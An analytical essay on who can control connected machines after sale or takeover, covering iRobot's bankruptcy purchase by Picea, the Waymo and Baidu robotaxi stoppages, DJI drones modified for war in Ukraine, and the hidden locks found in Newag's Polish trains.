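iRobot's finance chief gave the bankruptcy court the company's history under oath. Wong (2025), in *Declaration of Karian Wong in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, put sales at more than 50 million home robots since the first Roomba in 2002. In 2024 the company had about 42% of the American market and 65% of the Japanese one. Neither the declaration nor iRobot's announcements of the sale give the number still connected. It must be far below 50 million, because iRobot sold no Roomba with Wi-Fi until 2015 and many old machines have worn out.

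Picea, formerly called 3irobotix, was already the main manufacturer of iRobot's vacuums. By 2025 cheaper rivals and American tariffs had left iRobot short of cash. A possible buyer withdrew in October, iRobot stopped making scheduled payments to Picea, and Picea expressed interest in buying the company. On 24 November Picea's Hong Kong subsidiary bought iRobot's secured loans from funds linked to the investment firm Carlyle. According to Wong, the subsidiary paid less than the lowest estimate of iRobot's value in liquidation.

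iRobot filed for bankruptcy on 14 December with a plan already agreed. The loans, on which it owed about $190 million, became 95% of the new shares, and about $74 million of unpaid manufacturing bills became the other 5%. The old shareholders got nothing. Picea's subsidiary was the only creditor entitled to vote on the plan, and the voting opened and closed on the day of the filing. The judge approved the plan on 22 January and it took effect a day later, according to Stretto, the firm that handled the creditors' claims. The whole bankruptcy, from filing to new owner, took 40 days.

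Picea paid for iRobot by giving up about $264 million of debt, most of which it had bought at a discount. The Body Problem instead gives the purchase price as $140 million, which is roughly the market value that Fortune (2025) reported for iRobot in December. The debt comes to about $5 for every robot iRobot had ever sold. Even if only one in ten was still online, it comes to about $53 per connected robot, much less than a new Roomba costs. A failing company with a large fleet can be cheap because a maker's price depends on its prospects, and the machines it has already sold add little to them.

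### What passed to Picea

Picea gained control of iRobot by acquiring its shares, so iRobot did not have to transfer the cloud service or the apps. Under the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026), the company's property generally stayed with the reorganised iRobot, free of the old debts.

As far as the law allows, the order also stopped iRobot's suppliers from cancelling under contract clauses that let them leave if their customer changes hands. A firm that hosted part of the cloud service and distrusted Picea could not have used such a clause to leave. The robots' owners had no say either. iRobot (2025) told customers that the court's routine notices required no action from them.

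The cloud service is part of what Wong calls iRobot OS, the company's system of robot software, servers and apps. It supports features such as Dirt Detective, which sends the robot to the dirtiest rooms first. Whoever controls iRobot can end these services or start charging for them.

The iRobot Home app controls older robots, and the Roomba Home app controls newer models sold after March 2025. The two generations may therefore run quite different software. If so, anyone who wanted to alter the whole fleet would have to write and test at least two updates.

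Nobody has published who holds the keys that sign iRobot's updates. If the company owned them like its other property, it still has them, and Picea now controls the company that employs the people who use them. After iRobot cut about 40% of its workforce, its American companies had about 274 employees when they filed for bankruptcy, and its foreign subsidiaries had about 200 more. If employees resisted the new owner, it would have few people to replace, but it could lose the few who understood the older robots.

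Picea may have known the software of some iRobot models well before it owned the company. Wong states that iRobot designs its own robots, but the 2023 supply contract is called an "Original Design Manufacturer" agreement, a term for manufacturers that design products as well as build them. iRobot's January 2024 restructuring plan also mentioned partners in "joint design". If so, the purchase mainly added the authority to release updates for those models under iRobot's name.

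The customer data includes maps of people's homes, which, according to The Body Problem, iRobot's vacuums have stored in the cloud since 2018. Unlike the transfer of the other assets, the transfer of this data can't be fully reversed. If a government later forced Picea to sell iRobot, the next owner would get the servers and keys, but any copies of the maps that Picea had made would still exist.

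### iRobot Safe

iRobot set up a subsidiary, iRobot Safe Corporation, to keep American customers' data apart from its new owner. According to iRobot (2026), the subsidiary has an independent board of US citizens, its own chief executive and an independent Data Security Officer based in the United States. The court let iRobot transfer some of its contracts to the subsidiary. TWICE reports that the wider safeguards also cover European customers' data.

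This protects the maps better than a promise in a privacy policy would, because specific people have the job of refusing requests for them. But iRobot Safe is a subsidiary of a company that Picea wholly owns. iRobot calls the arrangement "enforceable" but doesn't say who could enforce it. If the American government can, Picea would risk a penalty by dismissing a board that refused its requests. If the arrangement rests only on iRobot's corporate documents, Picea may be able to change them.

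It is also unclear whether the separation extends to software. iRobot mentions protecting "connected devices" in its statement, but the duty it gives to iRobot Safe is to protect consumer data. The two are hard to separate, since a robot's software determines what it records and where it sends the recordings. If Picea could order an update without the subsidiary's consent, it could have the robots send their maps to a different server, bypassing the database that iRobot Safe guards. Giving iRobot Safe one of the keys needed to sign every release would let it block such an update, much as a fleet manager can under the Uptane standard for cars. iRobot has not announced such an arrangement.

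### The review that may or may not have happened

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign purchases for national security risks. On 8 January two members of Congress, Ritchie Torres and Zach Nunn, asked the Treasury Secretary for a review. *Reps. Torres and Nunn Call for National Security Review of iRobot Bankruptcy* (Office of Congressman Ritchie Torres, 2026) emphasises detailed maps of the inside of American homes and describes Picea as a recipient of Chinese government support.

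The government told the court on 20 January that CFIUS might review the deal and that a review could affect its timing, terms and completion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roomba Maker Bankruptcy Deal May Pose Security Risk, US Says* (2026). The judge approved the plan two days later. Knauth reported for Reuters, in *Judge clears bankrupt IRobot's sale to Chinese manufacturer*, that the sale still needed clearance from other American regulators and that Picea's lawyer said the company was talking to them. The deal closed on 23 January.

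Regulators may have cleared the purchase overnight, agreed to the safeguards beforehand, or left the matter open. CFIUS works largely in confidence, so the lack of an announcement proves little. The structure of iRobot Safe resembles conditions CFIUS has asked of other foreign buyers, which suggests the lawyers had the committee in mind. The Body Problem, written after the sale, found that CFIUS had not yet acted. The committee could still act, because it can examine a purchase after completion and the court's order preserves the government's regulatory powers.

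The lawmakers worried about spying, but Knauth notes that the government cited no specific security concern in its filing. No report on the sale describes an official asking who would sign the robots' software updates.

### The purchase that Amazon abandoned

Amazon had agreed more than three years earlier, in August 2022, to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion, later reduced to $1.4 billion. The European Commission opened a competition investigation in July 2023. According to Wong, after hearing from American and European authorities, the two companies concluded that they could not get approval, and they ended the agreement on 28 January 2024. Amazon blamed "undue and disproportionate regulatory hurdles", as WBUR (2025) reports, and paid a termination fee of $94 million.

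The agreement lasted almost 18 months, but Amazon never owned iRobot, so it never gained control of the cloud service or the update system. The great advantage of reviewing a purchase before it closes is that there are no copied data to delete and no altered robots to repair. But the authorities were judging the effect on competition, and they might have had much less reason to object to a buyer with no shop and no vacuums of its own.

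The delay also helped Picea, apparently without anyone intending it. iRobot borrowed $200 million in July 2023, partly to keep operating while the authorities examined the Amazon deal. Picea's subsidiary bought that debt in November 2025 and exchanged it for 95% of the company.

The University of Miami Law Review's *Blocked, Bankrupt, and Bought Abroad* argues that stopping Amazon led to Chinese ownership and harmed consumers. The history of the loan supports the claim about ownership, although iRobot had been losing market share for a decade and tariffs added more than $23 million to its costs in 2025. The harm to consumers is harder to establish. Blocking Amazon changed which buyer gained control of the fleet, but Amazon would have acquired the same maps and the same power to send updates. Whether Picea's control is worse for consumers depends on what each company would have done with them.

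### A Roomba without its servers

If Picea closed the cloud service, a Roomba should still work, but without the app or cloud connectivity, Fortune reported, citing The Verge. The owner can start it with a button on the robot, and it navigates with its own sensors and software. The owner could no longer start it from work or choose a single room on the app's map, which would be a nuisance for someone who just wants a clean floor.

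Some owners could keep more control than the robot's button provides, because many older Wi-Fi Roombas accept commands over the home network. The free home-automation program Home Assistant can use this connection to start the robot, stop it or send it back to its dock. The program needs the robot's password, which owners should retrieve while everything still works.

Two other makers have closed their servers, with very different results. Neato, an American maker of robot vacuums, shut down in 2023. Its German parent, Vorwerk, promised to keep the cloud service running for at least five years, but announced in autumn 2025, about halfway through that period, that the service would end. The app stopped working, so owners lost remote control and the schedules and maps they managed in the app. The vacuums still cleaned at the press of a button. Hobbyists have since connected small Wi-Fi boards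 to the service port of some models, which lets owners start and stop them remotely without Neato's servers.

Moxie, a talking companion robot for children that had cost about $800, depended much more on servers. It used language models running in the cloud, and without them it could not hold a conversation, which was its whole purpose. Its maker, the Californian company Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after a funding round failed. Customers heard of this only shortly before the service was due to end, and some had to explain it to their children.

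Embodied then helped its customers keep using their robots without its servers. It supported OpenMoxie, a free server program that a family can run on a home computer, and sent out a final update that let the robot connect to it. Owners had to install the update while Embodied's servers were still running. The family also needs an account with a company that provides a language model, so Moxie still depends on a cloud service, but the owner now has some choice of provider. Embodied used its control over the robots to give that control away, and a company that wanted to keep it would not have sent the update.

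### Replacing the cloud without the maker's help

Valetudo, a free program for robot vacuums, does not need the maker's cooperation. It runs on the robot and replaces the maker's cloud, so the robot can work without contacting the company. The owner controls the robot through a web page on the home network and can still use the map, set schedules and choose rooms. A technically confident owner can keep most of what the app offered while cutting off the maker's commands and updates.

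Valetudo replaces the servers but keeps the maker's firmware, along with anything hidden in it. The program also works only on certain models, mostly from Chinese brands such as Roborock and Dreame, and does not support Roombas.

To install other software, the owner must first gain full access to the robot's computer, often through an unintended security flaw. The flaws that let strangers into Unitree's robots were dangerous, but a similar flaw may be an owner's only way to shut out a maker that has been sold. A maker could fix such flaws and still let owners replace the software by allowing anyone physically with the robot to approve the change, for instance by holding down a button.

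Few owners will do any of this in advance, because setting up Valetudo can mean opening the robot, and most people have no reason to take apart a vacuum that works. A community can help enthusiasts keep their robots working after a shutdown, but it would hardly reduce the number of robots that the company's new owner could reach on the day of the purchase.

### What the purchase makes possible

The power to withhold service from robots already sold is the easiest for a buyer to acquire. Picea could shut down iRobot's servers without writing any software, and the Neato case shows that a parent company can do this despite an earlier promise.

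Buying the company is a better way to alter the robots than breaking into its systems, because the new owner can instruct the staff who already use the signing keys. The update would arrive in the usual app under a familiar name, from a company still headquartered in Massachusetts. The obstacles are the company's engineers, who might refuse or talk to the press, and possibly iRobot Safe.

No report on the sale describes Picea disabling a robot or sending a harmful update. This is weak evidence about how other buyers would act, because Picea makes vacuums and would lose customers if Roombas malfunctioned. A buyer who wanted the fleet for some other purpose would not have the same reason for restraint.

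Directing the robots is the least certain of the three. The app can start a Roomba from anywhere, so iRobot's servers already pass commands to robots. Someone in charge of those servers could probably start a great many at once. It is unknown whether they could also steer each one, because nobody has published a test like the one on DJI's Romo. Even with full control, the buyer would have only floor cleaners, with much the same physical limits as the Romo. iRobot also made military robots, including the PackBot, but it sold that business in 2016.

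## Robotaxis that the company never sells

A robotaxi company keeps its vehicles, unlike the vacuum maker that Picea bought, whose products were already in other people's homes. The robotaxi company supplies the driving software, decides where the cars go and brings them back to its own depots. A lender or leasing firm may hold legal title to some of the cars, but the passenger buys only a ride. Oslo's bus company could remove a SIM card, and a Tesla owner can postpone an update. A robotaxi passenger can do neither, so any limits on the company's control have to come from somewhere other than its customers.

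### Who decides what the car does

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading robotaxi operator in the United States. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 its fleet of 3,000 vehicles provided more than 400,000 rides a week. The onboard software steers, brakes and decides when to go. In uncertain situations, it sends a question to a remote assistance centre, where an agent might confirm, for example, that the car can safely cross a junction. The car can use the answer or reject it. Agents don't watch any car continuously. About 70 of them are on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars, which is enough only while few cars need help at once.

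About half of these agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). They cannot steer or drive the cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a team in the United States, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped car. The team's tool can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph in rare situations, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*.

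When the US senator Edward Markey questioned seven American operators in early 2026, Tesla replied that its staff can take over a car remotely and drive it at up to 10 mph. Staff at the other companies generally only advise the car, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Several of the seven said that a car which can't reach its remote assistance centre in time is often designed to put itself in a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over and stopping. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

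The companies also assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. An agent can therefore cause a car to break the law without controlling it directly.

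Restricting the agents protects passengers from a careless or malicious employee, but it does not restrict the company, which writes the software that filters the agents' advice and can change it with an update. The company also decides where its cars go between rides, and can order them to park or return to a depot. Whoever controls Waymo therefore does not need to steer the cars remotely. Other robots are hard to direct mainly because someone has to attend to each machine, but a robotaxi needs only a destination. The controller would still be limited to the areas and manoeuvres that the software can handle.

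### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests an agent's confirmation before it proceeds. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced this precaution early in its deployment, and the precaution had worked in smaller outages.

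Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. The cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal, the agents fell behind, and some cars sat at dark junctions waiting for an answer. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

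Fortune describes robotaxis that stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Some also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre on the internet and society, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

The outage also hit mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have lost contact with the agents. Waymo's filing mentions only the backlog, which probably explains most of the delays, because many of the cars' requests were evidently getting through.

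SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. That figure almost certainly counts stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the blackout area between noon and 11 pm. Those vehicles made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo also says that some of the stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. That leaves about 63 stops, which matches SFCTA's count of manual retrievals.

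According to SFCTA, at least three badly placed Waymos directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff also had trouble reaching the company, which in one case took almost an hour to respond.

The city could not command the cars, so the order had to come from Waymo. Lightsource reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called a Waymo chief executive to ask that the cars be removed immediately. Waymo does not mention the call in its own account and links the pause to officials' advice that residents stay off the streets. The company told the fleet to pull over and park, brought the cars back to its depots in waves, and resumed service in most of the city the next day.

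Waymo was slow to disclose what had happened. According to Waymo's filing, it told the commission on 9 January 2026 that its data on the stalls were confidential. It released the total three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives still declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

By then Waymo had changed the fleet's software so that the company could mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests for help. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, as saying that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The change removes the bottleneck that caused the December jams. It also replaces thousands of separate answers from agents with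 one setting for a whole region, so fewer employees have to cooperate to change the fleet's behaviour.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, called the failure "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley and his co-authors had proposed that regulators require robotaxi companies to join simulated emergencies. Such an exercise might well have exposed the shortage of agents. Regulators would learn less from it about a company whose new management wanted the cars to misbehave, since that management could cooperate fully during the test.

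### The stoppage in Wuhan

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had a larger failure on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, a city in central China. At 8:57 pm, police began receiving reports of cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were involved, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). These may have been only part of the local fleet, because the authorities later took hundreds of Apollo Go cars off the city's streets.

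One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road when his car stopped. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that his calls to customer service went unanswered and that, after half an hour, a recorded message blamed a "network issue". His journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Lu could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had hit some robotaxis from behind.

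Neither Baidu nor the authorities have published the cause. The police said on the night that they suspected a system failure, and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report from September, found that the company had still not explained it. The favoured explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought this more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars stopped at the same time. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a July commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix, states as fact that the lost connection triggered a safety rule that made the cars stop where they were.

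The recorded message about the network fits this explanation. But the commentary cites no investigation, and a faulty update or a mistaken command from the servers could also stop a hundred cars in one evening. Baidu's server records should show the cause.

If the Wuhan cars did lose contact, they failed for a different reason from the Waymos. In San Francisco, most cars could reach the control centre, but it was too busy to answer. In Wuhan, the link or the system behind it would have failed. The designers in both cases had treated stopping as the safe choice. That is often true for one car on a quiet street, but stopping is much less safe for a hundred cars in the traffic lanes of a big city.

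According to the Phoenix commentary, China's draft of a mandatory national standard, completed in June 2026, requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Passengers would be safer in cars that met this standard. A possible drawback is that outsiders would find it harder to stop such a car by cutting off its network.

### The power to withhold permits

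Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the day after the failure. Four weeks later, The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that regulators had stopped issuing new licences nationwide, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new test projects or expanding to new cities. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and three ministries did not respond to its questions, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

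The halt probably did happen. In July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that some cities had begun issuing permits again after an industry-wide review ended in late June, with the company Momenta among the first recipients. *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), cites separate reporting by Caixin that regulators ordered companies to inspect themselves and that several slowed their expansion. But the halt applied only to new permits, and Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

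Service in Wuhan took longer to return. In early August people could again order an Apollo Go car in three districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily found that users in one of these districts got rides, while users in another waited a long time and no car accepted their orders. Huxiu reports that in November the local authorities were still describing road tests to prepare for a phased return to commercial service. By then, a failure on a single evening had disrupted Baidu's business in its most important city for about eight months.

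In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether and where the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. The commission approved Waymo's latest expansion in a letter dated 14 August 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*. Before approving the expansion, commission staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during a major disruption.

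San Diego's public transport agency had objected to the expansion. Citing the December blackout, it warned that stalled Waymos could block its trolley tracks, and it wanted cities and counties to have a say. Commission staff ruled these arguments outside the scope of the review, partly because the commission had already decided such questions when it set up the permit system. A Californian city therefore has to persuade the state to act if its streets fill with stalled robotaxis.

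The state has considerable power when it intervenes. In 2023, regulators revoked the permit of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. Cruise eventually ceased operations, according to LexisNexis. For an ordinary business, the risk of losing its permit is probably the strongest reason to keep its fleet under control.

### Stopping a fleet from outside

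A permit restrains only a company that means to obey the law. If someone took over a robotaxi company and ignored an order to stop, the cars would still need electricity, and a car on the road all day has to recharge daily or nearly so. The cars would also need a mobile connection for new instructions, staff to respond to their requests for help, and mechanics to repair them. Huxiu lists charging and maintenance among the things that determine how much of the time a robotaxi can work. Utilities, network operators, landlords and employees could each refuse to supply their part.

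San Francisco's local utility dates the start of its significant outage to 1:09 pm. By about 3 pm, Waymo was already sending some cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. That was before the surge in questions and well before the company suspended the service. But cars with charged batteries kept driving for hours, so cutting off a depot would have little effect on the first afternoon.

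That delay is the main weakness of these outside limits, because a controller can give an order to the whole fleet at once. The order could simply be to stop across junctions, since a stationary car needs no charging, agent or connection to block the road until somebody moves it. The 63 manual retrievals in San Francisco were enough to alarm the city, even though nearly all the other stopped cars soon drove away by themselves. If a controller had ordered all 829 to stop and stay put, there would have been about 13 times as many cars to retrieve.

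People near the cars could still intervene. According to Waymo, emergency workers disengaged and moved at least two cars by hand during the blackout, and tow trucks can remove the rest. Passengers can get out if the doors open and traffic allows it. Inside the company, the engineers needed to prepare a hostile update could refuse. A dispatcher could also refuse to send the order, although the controller might need only one who agreed. Outsiders are therefore much better placed to end a long misuse of the fleet than to prevent a sudden one.

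### Robots for rent

Robotaxis are the clearest case of a company keeping its machines, but other robot makers also rent theirs out or charge for the work they do. Boston Dynamics both sells and leases its robot Spot. The American company Knightscope supplies its security patrol robots by subscription. In 2024 another American company, Agility Robotics, agreed to provide its humanoid robot, Digit, to the logistics company GXO under a multi-year service contract. These examples do not show what share of robots in 2026 is supplied this way, and many makers, including Unitree and DJI, sell theirs outright.

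A maker has more legal power over a robot it rents out than over one it has sold. It can end the contract and demand the machine back, and it may be able to require updates that a buyer could decline. But a leased Spot works in the customer's plant, where staff can switch it off or block its connection. The staff don't own the Spot, but their physical access to it gives them a defence they would not have against a passing robotaxi.

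## Drones and trains whose owners removed the maker's control

An owner with physical access to a machine can switch it off or, with enough time and skill, change its software or settings so that the maker's restrictions no longer apply. Russian and Ukrainian forces have done this to drones from DJI, the company that makes the Romo vacuum. In Poland, an independent workshop hired hackers to revive trains that would not start after it had serviced them.

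### How DJI's drones kept reaching the front

The DJI drones best known from the war in Ukraine are Mavics, small quadcopters designed for filming. Ukrainian forces used them for years before the 2022 invasion, and both sides now use them to watch the enemy, direct artillery and drop explosives (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine unveils new Mavic alternative, but Chinese dependence persists*).

In March 2022 the Ukrainian government called on DJI to ground any of its drones that Russia's military was using, according to Caixin's *Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine* (2022). A month later DJI suspended all business in both countries. DJI (2022) attributed this to an internal review of compliance requirements. The company also said that it "abhors any use of our drones to cause harm", as quoted in Gordon's *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine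 and Russia* (2022). The suspension was withholding on the four grades of control. DJI mainly withheld new drones, and the ones soldiers already had kept flying.

New drones also kept arriving. Both armies typically buy them through third parties, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. Once DJI has sold a drone to a trader in another country, it has little control over who buys it next. Laichter says China's export rules in theory ban exporters from shipping even ordinary drones if they know or should know that the drones are for military use. Exporters are less likely to know this when the drones pass through several traders.

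Four years after the suspension, the Ukrainian state ordered 11,300 Matrice 4 drones from DJI and 2,825 drones from DJI's Chinese rival Autel for about 2.5 billion hryvnias in total, according to Komersant's *Over 14,000 drones for the front lines* (2026). The defence ministry's orders for such drones had already set a record in January and February, and dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense has contracted a record volume of Mavic, Autel* (2026) reports that combat units regularly lose them and need quick replacements. The suspension may have made the drones more expensive and harder to get, but both armies still got them.

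### Flying without DJI's servers

A DJI Mavic takes its commands by radio from the pilot's controller, so it can fly offline, where DJI can't reach it. DroneXL passed on advice that Ukrainian owners should install no updates, turn off geolocation and register their drones outside Ukraine.

That advice could only keep out new restrictions, but a feature already in the drones was endangering their pilots. DJI drones broadcast identifying data that the company's AeroScope receiver can pick up. C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022) describes Russian forces using AeroScope to find drone operators and shell them. An instructor said casualties were high at first because operators took too few precautions. In May 2022 Ukrainian operators discovered a program that turned off the broadcast with a command already in DJI's firmware.

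DJI's software also limits where its drones can fly by comparing their position with a map of restricted zones. The company has since loosened these limits for civilians in some countries, turning its no-fly zones into warnings. It made the change in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024, according to Mezha's *Drone maker DJI shuts down its system for restricting flights* (2025), and in the United States in January 2025, according to AVweb's *Firmware Update Removes Geofencing From DJI Drones*.

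Autel may have tried to ground its drones across the whole war zone. sUAS News' *Geofencing coming to Autel products* (2023) reproduced a notice that the company would add no-fly zones covering all of Russia and Ukraine, among other places, through an online update. sUAS News considered its source reliable but was still waiting for Autel to reply. The listed models included the Evo Max 4T, and Ukraine ordered 1,825 of those in 2026, so either the restriction never took effect, Autel lifted it, or the army knows how to avoid it.

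### Who modifies the drones, and how many

The best-known supplier of modified drone firmware on the Russian side is a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, the group opened a Telegram channel in July 2023 and a few weeks later released "1001", an altered version of DJI's software for the Mavic 3. It stops the drone from broadcasting its identity, removes the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, and lets the drone fly without GPS, which protects it from false position signals. The Record adds that it allows larger batteries.

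The group does not publish the firmware. It supplies specially prepared laptops to service centres, more than 400 of them by August 2024, and soldiers bring their drones there. Shakirov thinks the group does this to keep the software from civilians and Ukrainians. It also means that very few people need to understand DJI's firmware, because technicians at the service centres only have to install what the group has written.

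The group claimed more than 90,000 modified drones by August 2024, about 200,000 by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May 2025. Nobody outside the group can check these numbers, and DroneXL (2024) reports that Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, doubted the first figure. Shakirov finds them plausible because they amount to 500 to 560 drones a day, or one or two for each service centre. Even if the group counted honestly, the total may include drones that came back for a newer version, and many of the drones must have been lost since.

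Russian military bloggers later gave a figure of more than 400,000. Robotics Press' *400,000 Modified DJI Mavics in Ukraine Redefine the Western Procurement Risk Calculus* treats it as a rough order of magnitude. Russia has probably modified hundreds of thousands of DJI drones. These figures do not include the drones that Ukrainians have modified.

The modified drones freed soldiers from DJI's limits but made them depend on the volunteers. In the summer of 2025 unknown attackers broke into the volunteers' servers, put a false message on the service centres' laptops and shut the servers down. The group told the centres to stop using the laptops, which halted its installations. It checked the firmware from the previous week and found no changes. If the attackers had altered the firmware, they could have put their own code into every drone the centres modified next. Someone who took over a maker's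 update channel could do much the same. Ukraine's military intelligence agency attacked another Russian program for modifying DJI drones in February 2024, according to its own report, *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* (2024).

### What DJI could do with an update

DJI's best-documented attempt to block modified software came well before the invasion. After reports that owners were changing flight settings to get around its no-fly zones, DJI issued an update for all its drones to stop this and said it would release further updates unannounced. Owners who installed the update lost their changes, but DroneLife (2017) found that older DJI firmware was widely available, so they could go back to an earlier version and modify the drone again.

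DJI could also put pressure on owners who declined its updates. In August 2017 it made an update mandatory for its small Spark drone, and Fortune (2017) reported that DJI's products stop working if their owners do not install the latest software. DJI said it did this for flight safety. A Spark owner who refused the update would have kept the old software but been unable to fly the drone.

An army can avoid such updates by keeping its drones offline, but it cannot choose the firmware on new ones. If DJI fixes a weakness at the factory, the people who modify new drones have to find another. The Russian group had reached version 53 of its firmware when Shakirov wrote about it. An army that loses drones every day therefore needs people to keep breaking DJI's protections for as long as the war lasts.

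Modified firmware does not stop a supplier from restricting a service the machine needs to work. Some Ukrainian drones use Starshield, a satellite service that the American company SpaceX provides to governments and armed forces. Safronov (2026), in *Starshield Connectivity Begins Dropping on Ukrainian Drones at Speeds Above 72 km/h*, reports that SpaceX restricted the terminals in Ukraine on its own initiative on the night of 14 October. Ukrainian soldiers had the drones and terminals, but even if an engineer removed every restriction from a terminal, SpaceX could still refuse to connect it to its satellites.

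Ukraine is also trying to replace the Mavic altogether. In November 2026 the defence ministry and the state defence technology cluster Brave1 tested Mavic-type reconnaissance drones from nine Ukrainian makers, according to Ukrinform's *Українські дрони на заміну Mavic пройшли тестування* (2026). The Ukrainian maker Vyriy advertises a range of up to 30 km, about twice that of a Mavic. Laichter cautions that Ukrainian-made drones still need some Chinese components.

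### The Polish trains that would not start

Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-western Poland, runs Impuls electric trains built by the Polish company Newag. When some of them were due for a major overhaul, SPS, an independent workshop, won the contract in competition with Newag. In 2022 SPS took the first trains apart, serviced them according to the maker's manual and put them back together. The onboard computers showed no fault, but the trains would not move.

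SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish team known for its success in hacking competitions. They copied the software from the trains' control computers, compared working trains with stranded ones, and had the trains running by the end of that summer, after about two months. They have said that they cleared the locks without rewriting the control software, whereas the Russian volunteers had to write their own version of the drones' software.

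In December 2023, the team publicly reported that the software contained hidden conditions under which a train would lock itself. One condition used the train's GPS position and a list of coordinates for several independent workshops. If a train stayed at one of them for days, it would not start again. Other conditions were triggered by a long period without normal running, a replaced component, or a date. Whoever wrote the conditions had put them in the software beforehand, so they could disable a train without anyone sending it a command, and cutting its mobile connection would not have helped.

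Newag denied putting any hidden conditions in its software. It called the accusations slander by competitors, accused the hackers of breaking the law and endangering passengers by interfering with the trains, and wanted the trains they had worked on taken out of service. It later sued SPS and the hackers. In December 2024 members of Dragon Sector described a 140-page claim against them for copyright infringement and unfair competition. They also counted six official investigations, some criminal and some under competition law. At that time no court had ruled on who wrote the hidden conditions.

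Dragon Sector worked for a competitor of Newag, which is a reason for caution. But a list of rival workshops is hard to explain as a safety feature or a programming mistake. Dragon Sector also found locking conditions in other railways' trains, so an outsider who planted them would have needed access to the software of several fleets. Team members said that one operator had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a train, which took Newag ten minutes, while the company maintained that it knew nothing of any locks. On this evidence, Newag is the most likely source of the locks, though a court may have better information.

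### What the soldiers and the workshop had in common

Both groups had physical access to the machines. Dragon Sector could connect its own equipment to the trains' computers, and Russian technicians can plug a drone into a laptop. The jailbreak for John Deere tractors needed physical access too. Possession also kept the maker from taking the machine back or interrupting the work.

The machines also contained everything they needed to operate. A Mavic with its limits removed flies with the same motors, camera and flight software as before. The Impuls trains had been carrying passengers until they went in for service. The people who unlocked the drones and trains had to find and remove a restriction, which is much easier than writing the software that flies a drone or runs a train.

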